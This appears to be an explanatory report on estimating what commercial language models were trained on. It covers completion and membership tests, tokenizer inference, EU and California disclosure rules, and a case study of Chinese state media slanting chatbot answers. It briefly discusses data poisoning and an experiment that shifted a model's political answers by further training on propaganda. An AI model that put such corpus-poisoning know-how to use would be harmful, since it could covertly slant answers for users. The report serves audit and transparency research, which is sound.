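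In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, which combines this test with searches of Common Crawl. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023. A base model suits this test better than an assistant because post-training can hide what a model memorised. The table shows the results.

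| Material | What Common Crawl holds | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No reproduction |
| Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites built with JavaScript | Pages with no article text, in the cases checked | No reproduction |
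| A Chinese broadcaster's press release, of a kind that Glassbridge sites host without JavaScript | Readable text | Almost word for word |
| The English-language site of Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No test, because most pages are too recent |

Because Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, a model trained on its copies of Glassbridge pages could learn nothing from the articles.

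The 17 captures all contain one article, whereas the 10,000 pages contain many, which makes the contrast between the two numbers less surprising. Memorisation depends on how often the model trains on each text. If the 10,000 pages held 5,000 articles captured twice each, each would have far fewer copies than the RT article. DFRLab suggests that the 17 captures explain why the model knew the RT article so well, but Meta's deduplication could have removed most of them. Copies that the search missed may also have contributed.

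DFRLab also takes the result for Reliable Russian News as evidence that archiving a page does not guarantee that a model trains on it. That is true, but a failed completion doesn't prove that the model never trained on the text. Earlier research that Nik Khah cites found that verbatim memorisation increases with model size, the number of copies of the text and prompt length. A model that trained on a page once may be unable to recite it, or may need a longer prompt to do so. It may also have learned an article's claims without its wording.

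A researcher can calibrate the test by first running it on a model whose training data are public, counting the copies of each news article in the corpus and finding the number at which completions start to succeed. If completions almost never succeed for articles with two copies, a failure on the secret-data model is only weak evidence that its corpus left out a site whose articles were each captured twice. The threshold may be lower for a larger model, so the result is only a rough guide.

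A successful completion does not show which website supplied the text or whether the developer got it from Common Crawl. It also does not show that a chatbot would endorse the article's claims, because a base model given the opening of an RT article tends to continue in RT's style.

DFRLab's boldest claim in the audit is that the 40,000 Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on issues of interest to Russian foreign policy, but it did not test this. A single crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. If processing kept them at the average rate for OLMo 3's web data (just under 4%), about 1,500 would remain.

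The Pravda pages are better compared with other pages on the same subjects, which DFRLab did not count. DFRLab cites the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents are enough to compromise a large model, but that experiment did not test opinions. The Pravda pages might well affect answers about little-known events, but "almost certainly" is too strong.

### Membership tests

Membership tests use a subtler sign of training than recitation. They treat a low loss on a text, meaning accurate prediction, as a sign that the model trained on it. But some text is easy to predict even if it was not in the training data. A model might have a lower loss on "The council will meet again on Tuesday", which was not in its training data, than on an unusual sentence it trained on many times.

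Nik Khah tested how well loss identifies training text when the number of copies is known. He took sentences from the middle of six novels and counted their copies in OLMo 2's corpus. He made most of the comparison sentences by replacing one word in an original sentence with a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house", and searching the corpus to confirm that it had no exact copies of the new version. He also tested twelve famous lines.

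The table shows the results for an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random training sentence has a lower loss than a random comparison sentence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Sentences | Copies in the corpus | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| From the middle of novels | 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| From the middle of novels | 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
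| From the middle of novels | 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | Median of about 1,200 | 0.83 |

Scores for text with fewer than 1,000 copies are close to chance. They also do not rise with the number of copies, though they should if the test were detecting training. The score for famous lines is much higher but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.98.

The choice of comparison text can also make a test look better than it is. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with ordinary modern sentences written for the study, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.94. For a newspaper, the obvious comparison is with articles published after the model's training data ends, but those articles cover different events. A test could then score well by detecting differences in date or subject. Nik Khah cites work in which simple classifiers that did not use the model at all performed as well as published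 membership tests by detecting such differences.

Even the one-word changes are an imperfect comparison. The original sentence had a lower loss than its altered version in at least 92% of pairs. In the two smaller models, the gap was the same size whether the original had one copy or several hundred. The original's loss was apparently lower because the author's word fitted better. A test that only compared each original with its altered version would therefore appear over 90% accurate while mostly measuring good style.

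### How pooling creates a false signal

To avoid comparing different sentences, Nik Khah ran each sentence through two models of similar size, one from the OLMo 2 family and one from the Pythia family. For each sentence, he calculated two differences:

count difference = log(copies in OLMo 2's corpus) − log(copies in the Pile)

loss difference = OLMo 2's loss − Pythia's loss

If training on more copies lowers the loss, the loss difference should correlate negatively with the count difference. Both losses are measured on the same sentence, so the effects of its length and difficulty largely cancel out.

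A remaining problem is that a model family may predict a whole book better for other reasons, such as more text from the same period in its corpus. The made-up example below has four sentences from each of two books.

| Book | Count differences | Loss differences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2 | −0.3, −0.1, −0.3, −0.1 |
| B | −1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 |

Within book A, the average loss difference is −0.2 whether the count difference is 1 or 2, so the correlation is zero. It is also zero within book B. Across all eight sentences, the correlation is −0.8 because OLMo 2 predicts book A better and its corpus happens to contain more copies of that book, even though extra copies of a sentence make no difference within either book.

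Nik Khah's real data shows a similar pattern. Within books, the correlation with the number of copies was −0.08 for a pair of models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for a pair with about 13 billion, so the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation. Between books, treating each novel as a single point, the correlation was −0.94 for the smaller pair. A researcher who pooled all the sentences could have mistaken this difference between novels for strong evidence of memorisation.

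Memorisation of whole books could explain the between-book correlation, but the correlation should then be stronger in larger models, and it was only −0.49 for the larger pair. With six points, neither correlation is precise. The interval method used earlier for policy issues gives a rough range of −0.93 to 0.53 for the larger pair's correlation.

Sentences with more than 1,000 copies leave a clearer trace, but they are famous, and famous sentences are common in every large corpus. All twelve famous lines had more copies in OLMo 2's corpus than in the Pile. A low loss on one of them could come from its exact copies or from related text, such as quotations, parodies and discussion, and comparing these two corpora is not enough to tell which.

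Larger models may be easier to test. For the famous lines, tokens in the original were typically about 1.7 times as probable as those in the altered version in the 1-billion-parameter model, 2.2 times in the 7-billion model and 2.5 times in the 13-billion model. Memorization is a more likely cause of this increase than style, because the gap for ordinary sentences grew less. Commercial models are often much larger, but the evidence so far comes from twelve sentences. For now, a low loss on a newspaper article is poor evidence that a model trained on it.

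### What a tokenizer reveals

Companies that keep their corpora secret often publish their tokenizers so customers can estimate what a request will cost. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The ordered list of merges therefore records which pair was most frequent at each step.

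Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used such lists to estimate what text a tokenizer was built from. A simplified example has only two kinds of text, English and program code, with these made-up frequencies per 1,000 pairs:

| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 6 |
| ; + line break | 0 | 24 |
| ( + ) | 0 | 20 |

Suppose the tokenizer merged the semicolon and line break first, then "th", then the brackets. If a is the share of code, each step sets a limit on it:

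24a ≥ 30(1 − a) + 6a, so a is at least 62.5%

30(1 − a) + 6a ≥ 20a, so a is at most 68%

Thousands of merges make the limits much tighter. Because the frequencies are estimated from samples and are never exactly right, Hayase and colleagues' program looks for the shares that come closest to satisfying all the limits.

In tests on tokenizers built from known mixtures of five languages, the method's typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guessing. For mixtures of five kinds of English text and code, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because these share more vocabulary. The error also depends on the samples used to estimate the frequencies. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia instead of web text raised it from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

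For commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that 63% of the training text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the training text for GPT-4o's was not in English. But a tokenizer's training text may differ from the model's. Meta reported that 82% of the first Llama model's training data came from two web collections and 4.5% from books, while the method estimated that its tokenizer's training text was 11% web text and 23% books.

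Developers also reuse tokenizers. An early OLMo model used one built on the Pile, so this method would have described the Pile instead of OLMo's own corpus, Dolma. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so only the remaining 27,744 reflect Meta's own choice of text.

Later research has extended the idea in several directions:

- **Single tokens.** A tokenizer usually numbers its tokens in the order it created them, so low numbers tend to mean common tokens. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, learned this relationship from known corpora and used it to estimate each token's share of a hidden one. The best settings had an average error of 3% of the true share. Averaged over settings, the error ranged from 4% to 24%, depending on the known corpora.
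- **Whole datasets.** *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes building tokenizers with and without a dataset, then checking which group shares more of the dataset's distinctive tokens with the target.
- **Generated text.** For *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers had models write freely from an empty prompt and classified the results. Across models, the share of web-like text correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in the training data.

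Developers can make some of this harder by withholding the tokenizer's merge list, which contains more information than the vocabulary alone. According to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), a tokenizer can work without that list. But Zhang and colleagues' method needs only the numbered vocabulary, so a developer might have to scramble the numbers too.

These methods can suggest how much of a corpus is code, French or books, but they cannot show how many pages call a dam unsafe, because pages that call it safe use nearly the same tokens.

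### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summaries required by the EU's AI Act must contain. Each summary covers the data used at every stage from pretraining to post-training, but not the pages that a search tool retrieves while the model is in use.

Among other things, providers have to name large public datasets, list the main domains they scraped, and state whether they used conversations with users or the output of other models. They do not have to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". They report the total amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. If a newspaper supplied 20 million tokens and the provider chose the middle range, the newspaper's share of the text could be anywhere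 from 0.0002% to 2%.

Two other rules limit what the summary can show about a particular source. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all public data of the same type, such as text. Wikipedia makes up about 0.04% of OLMo 3's pretraining mixture, so a developer with a similar mixture would not have to name it. The list of domains covers only what the provider scraped itself or had others scrape for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so the provider has to identify the dataset but not the websites in it, and a newspaper in the training data could be missing from the list.

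The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission, its AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

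Providers published more summaries as enforcement approached. In March 2026, only four providers had published summaries, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), and all four made small or open-source models. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page that tracks the summaries, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

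The lab had graded 64 of the summaries, and only 11 received a B or better for usefulness. Those came from Adobe and from smaller or more open developers, such as the Swiss AI Initiative, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

The next table shows what a complete EU summary could tell someone interested in the newspaper's reports about the dam.

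| Question | Can the summary answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is an article too recent for the model to have trained on it? | Usually, from the latest date of data collection |
| Did the developer use Common Crawl? | Yes, if it was a large part of the public data |
| Did the developer's own crawler collect a lot from the newspaper's site? | Yes, if the site is in the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
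| Did the model train on output from other AI models? | Yes |
| How many times did the model train on each article? | No |
| What share of the text about the dam calls it unsafe? | No |

In practice, the third answer may also be missing, because no provider had listed its domains when AIAL (the same lab) checked in August.

The Commission also recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on content from a domain not on the list. The newspaper could therefore ask a developer, but the developer does not have to answer.

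### What California requires

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include how the developer cleaned and processed the data, and when it collected the data and first used each dataset, PYMNTS reports. The law does not specify how detailed the summary must be. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published disclosures.

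xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* points out that the judge did not rule that the law was constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

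xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* said that a decision was expected later in the year. Even if the law survives, a high-level summary will not give the counts needed to estimate a model's exposure to one newspaper or one opinion. It could still help a researcher choose a proxy corpus, for example by showing which public datasets the developer used and when it collected its own data.

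## A worked case of Chinese state media, from crawl to chatbot answers

Government control of the press is one of the few influences on web text that researchers have traced from a crawl to the answers of commercial chatbots. Waight, Yang and colleagues conclude in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that governments already influence what chatbots write by controlling media that end up in the training data. The article reports six studies. Each result supports one link in the argument but has at least one other possible explanation.

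| Study | What the team did | Link it supports | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared Chinese web text with state media | State text is in a public corpus | Official wording spreads without anyone copying these articles |
| 2 | Had commercial models complete state-media phrases | The models trained on such text | The models learned the phrases from quotations elsewhere |
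| 3 | Trained an open model further on state news | Such text can change answers | The text came late in training and undiluted |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Answers about China are more favourable in Chinese | Other differences between Chinese and English training text |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with real users' questions | Users meet this difference | The same as for study 4 |
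| 6 | Compared 37 other countries | The difference follows press freedom | Other ways in which countries with a free press differ |

### State text in a public corpus

The first study searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. The team compared them with two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media. One has about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project's classifier identified as following a script from the central authorities. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

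To find shared text, the team cut every document into overlapping five-word sequences and calculated the cosine similarity of the sequence counts. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula simplifies to:

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

A web document counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 with any state article. For an article of 100 sequences and a web page of 400, that takes 40 shared sequences, because 40/√(100 × 400) is 0.2. A single run of 44 identical words is enough, though it covers only about a tenth of the page. A page that reprints the whole article can still fail to match if it has more than 2,500 sequences in total, because the rest of its text pulls the score below 0.2.

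The team chose the cut-off after two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that in 86% of them, one text copied the other or both copied a shared source. The other assistant's figure was 95%. Most matches were not full reprints, and many were pages that combined several unrelated texts.

In total, 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents with political keywords, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%. The highest rate was for documents containing the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session". A page with all three terms is probably about official business and therefore likely to use official wording, so 24% is not a good estimate for Chinese political writing in general.

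Counting by website would have missed most of this text, because only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. Waight and colleagues suggest that the wording reached the other sites in two ways. Some outlets have to print the scripts, and the crawler collects their pages. More often, they think, standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet without direct instructions. In that case, a match is evidence that the state influences how people write, but it doesn't show that the page took its text from a particular article.

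The article compares the 1.64% with the 0.04% of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia's own website, a difference of about 41 times. But the first figure includes copies on any site, while the second includes only pages that Wikipedia hosts. The second also leaves out two of CulturaX's five sources, which lack reliable web addresses, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website. The article's supplement makes a fairer comparison by applying the same overlap test to about 746,000 Wikipedia articles. These matched 0.13% of CulturaX's Chinese documents, so state text matched about 12 times as often as Wikipedia did.

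In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead searched Common Crawl by website, looking for 326 domains belonging to the Chinese government and state media. They found content from 325, according to a machine-written summary from Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. A domain counts as found even if the crawl holds only one of its pages, so this figure doesn't measure how much state text the crawl contains or how much survived filtering. The summary nonetheless describes it as confirmation that such content is pervasive in training data.

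### Signs that commercial models trained on it

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so the second study used a completion test. The team selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese documents in CulturaX. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five GPT and Claude models and compared the continuations with the real endings. They measured the difference by edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They counted a continuation as memorised if the distance was below 0.4.

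The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases. A stricter cut-off of 0.2 roughly halved the rate for state phrases.

Official language is repetitive, so a model might be able to complete its phrases without having memorised them. Waight and colleagues checked this by counting how many different ways each ten-word opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state openings always had the same ending, compared with 44% of the general ones, so the state phrases were harder to predict. But many of the memorised phrases are slogans, such as a formula about the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". A model could have learned those from a school website or a foreign newspaper that quoted them.

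Longer passages make better evidence. The team took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day and tested the five models on three consecutive sentences chosen at random from each. At least one of the models completed 37 different passages. Claude Opus reproduced word for word the ending of one about the training of legal officials.

Some of the other completions are less convincing. One passage is a photo caption about a rocket launch, followed by an article that begins with the same sentence. The prompt therefore already contained most of the ending, and a model could have copied it. A passage about Xi's New Year address has the same flaw. The remaining passages still make it likely that these models trained on scripted news, though not necessarily on copies from Common Crawl.

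### What further training on state news does

The third study tested whether such text can change a model's answers. The team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three collections:

- **Scripted news**, from the collection used in study 1.
- **Unscripted news** from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
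- **General web text**, a random sample of other Chinese documents in CulturaX, matched by length.

Every version, including the original model, then received the same fine-tuning on about 6,700 examples, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o judged whether each version with extra training answered 144 questions about China more favourably than the original did. If the extra training had no effect, each of these versions would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

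After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the 95% interval around 80% is about 73% to 87%. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and some from news in the state-controlled press. Only the difference between scripted and unscripted news is evidence of an effect from the scripts themselves, and that comparison is imperfect. The topic categories were broad, such as "business and finance", so the two sets of articles could cover different events.

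The percentages also do not show how much more favourable an answer was, but the article gives an example. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 training examples, the model trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country. The one trained on unscripted news described it as a hybrid system rather than an autocracy, and the one trained on general web text still described it as autocratic.

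In the referees' reports that *Nature* published with the article, one anonymous referee objected that this experiment does not resemble commercial training. The referee argued that real corpora mix state media with neutral and critical text, whereas this fairly small model was trained on almost nothing but propaganda, which made the result unsurprising. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a large fraction of CulturaX's text on sensitive subjects. They added that two of the three collections were not scripted propaganda, and that fine-tuning came afterwards, so the state articles were not the last thing the model was trained on.

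These replies answer only part of the objection. Even for the keywords with the highest match rate in study 1, about three quarters of the documents did not match state text, whereas every document in the scripted condition came from the state. The article warns that later examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones, and it presents the experiment as a demonstration of a plausible mechanism, not a copy of commercial training.

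The effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, so it isn't specific to Llama 2. But it shrank when the team translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. Commercial developers often fine-tune in many languages, so the same articles may affect their models less.

The effect of scripted news was strongest for questions in Chinese. Among other writing systems, it was largest for traditional Chinese characters, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified characters in the training text. If commercial models behave the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

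### Asking the same question in two languages

The fourth study tested that prediction by asking a model the same question in both languages and comparing the answers. This comparison is useful for closed models because the developer, parameters and question stay the same.

The team asked GPT-3.5 about political leaders, institutions and systems, and translated each answer into the other language so that raters could not tell which prompt had produced it. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

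With a similar set of questions and language models as judges, the contrast appeared in all four models tested.

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The questions about other countries make it unlikely that models are simply more positive in Chinese, whatever the subject. However, the 52.8% average for those questions combines some where most raters preferred the Chinese-prompted answer with others where most preferred the English-prompted one. In the larger test, answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese, while those about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. The prompt's language therefore affects answers about some countries besides China.

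Another explanation is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English, with or without state media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their main task is to separate the influence of state media from the influence of these views. The contrast alone cannot separate them, because both make the Chinese training text more favourable to China.

The comparison also can't show which language is responsible for the gap. Suppose a model describes China's courts in neutral terms in Chinese and critically in English. The Chinese-prompted answer would be judged more favourable to China, but the cause could be critical coverage in the English-language press, or English post-training that encourages criticism of authoritarian governments. The argument relies heavily on the team's assumption that the model's English answers are a reasonable stand-in for those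 of a model trained without Chinese state media.

The fifth study repeated the test with 822 real chatbot prompts from WildChat and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. All four models again answered more favourably in Chinese. This makes it less likely that the researchers' choice of questions produced the result, but it leaves open the same explanations as the fourth study did.

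The team estimated from a hand-checked sample that 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. In about half of those, users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and in 30% they sought information or an opinion. A slanted essay might spread further than a slanted answer because other people may read it.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

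If people everywhere write more kindly about their own country in their own language, models should favour every country in its own language. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, such as Poland, Turkmenistan and Sweden. The team put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

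The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the national-language answer was less favourable. National pride alone would not produce this pattern, so the study is the best evidence against the main rival explanation for study 4.

Several other checks support it. When the team asked about the United States in the same languages, the link with press freedom generally disappeared, so the relationship doesn't arise just because models are more positive in languages with less training text, such as Turkmen. Using Spanish instead of English as the reference language gave similar results, as did using Chinese in three of the four models, so a peculiarity of English text is unlikely to explain the pattern. Five alternative measures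 of censorship and media control also gave broadly similar results.

But countries with a free press differ from the rest in other ways too. They tend to be richer and more democratic, and people in a well-governed country may criticise their leaders online for reasons that have little to do with press freedom. The 37 countries are also not independent data points, because several of those with low scores are former Soviet republics that share much of their history, and all six in the freest group are Nordic or Baltic. A researcher could test the role of press freedom further by comparing countries within a region, or by following one country as its press became less free.

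### Newer models

The models in these audits were old when the article appeared. The human raters judged answers that GPT-3.5 wrote in November 2023, and the newest model in the main studies was GPT-4o. The team therefore repeated three of the studies on newer models and published the results on the companion website.

According to the site's *Model Audit*, the contrast between Chinese and English appeared in all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pattern across countries also held. Messing (2026), a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries, but does not explain how he calculated it. If he averaged the scores of several models first, the correlation would probably be stronger than for any single model.

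These results show that the effect is not limited to an earlier generation of chatbots. They are weaker evidence on whether it has grown, because the method changed. In the original studies, refusals went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The new studies exclude every question that a model refused in either language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions. This can raise or lower a model's score, depending on which language it refuses in more often.

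Messing also reports that newer models complete state-media phrases far more often than older ones did. Larger models do tend to memorise more, but the test also became easier. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the new method looks for the ending anywhere in a model's output instead of only at the start. The team applied this method to both old and new models, but the new ones could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which gave more places for a match. The new models were also told to continue the text without commentary. Comparing state phrases with general phrases within one model is safer, since both were tested the same way.

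DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, shows a limit of the language contrast. Its English answers were already strongly pro-China, so its Chinese answers about China won only 59% of comparisons, the smallest gap that *Model Audit* mentions. It favoured China more than any other model in both languages, but a researcher who looked only at the contrast might have called it one of the least affected.

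### Language models as judges

Apart from the human ratings of GPT-3.5, language models made all the judgements about which answer was more favourable. In the original audits, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, so a judge might have shared the slant it was supposed to detect.

For study 4, three research assistants labelled a sample of the pairs. The team used these labels to correct its estimates, which barely changed. That check covered only Chinese and English. For the 37 countries, the team tried a different judge for the Claude models and got similar results. *Cross-National Audit* also describes a panel of six judges for most of the newer models. Agreement among judges is reassuring, but it would not reveal an error they all make, such as misreading polite phrases in Tajik as praise. Native speakers could check for this by rating a sample of answers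 from a few countries at each end of the press-freedom index.

### Whether the six studies add up

Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive. They argue that the influence of state media control is the explanation that best fits all six. This is a reasonable way to argue when nobody can run the ideal experiment, but it depends on how many rival explanations each study rules out, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

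new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if state text is the cause / probability of the result if the rival is the cause)

Suppose someone considers state text and the opinions of ordinary Chinese writers equally likely causes of the language contrast. Both explanations predict the results of studies 4 and 5, so those results leave the odds at 1 to 1, however many questions the team asks. If the pattern across countries is three times as likely under the state-text explanation, study 6 raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why study 6 matters more here than a second or third audit in Chinese.

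Censorship is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. Suppose people write 100 pages about a leader, 60 favourable and 40 critical, and censors delete 30 of the critical ones. The favourable share rises from 60% to 86%, though the state wrote none of the pages. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state media control, so their title would still be correct. But studies 1 to 3 are about text that the state wrote or selected, and a developer who removed all of that text would still have a web that is missing the deleted criticism.

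The referee who criticised study 3 also argued that earlier research had already found political differences between languages. The team agreed that those findings match study 4, but said its own contribution was to connect them to state media. That connection is the least certain part of the argument. There is good evidence that web corpora contain state text, that commercial models have trained on some of it, and that their answers about China are more favourable in Chinese. Study 3 also provides evidence that such text can shift a model's answers in this way, but it is still unknown how much of the difference between languages in commercial models comes from state text.

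A developer of an open-data model could measure this more directly by training two models from scratch on the same multilingual corpus, one without the 3.1 million matching documents and the other without an equal amount of unmatched Chinese text on the same subjects. If state text is a major cause, the contrast between Chinese and English answers should be clearly smaller in the first model.
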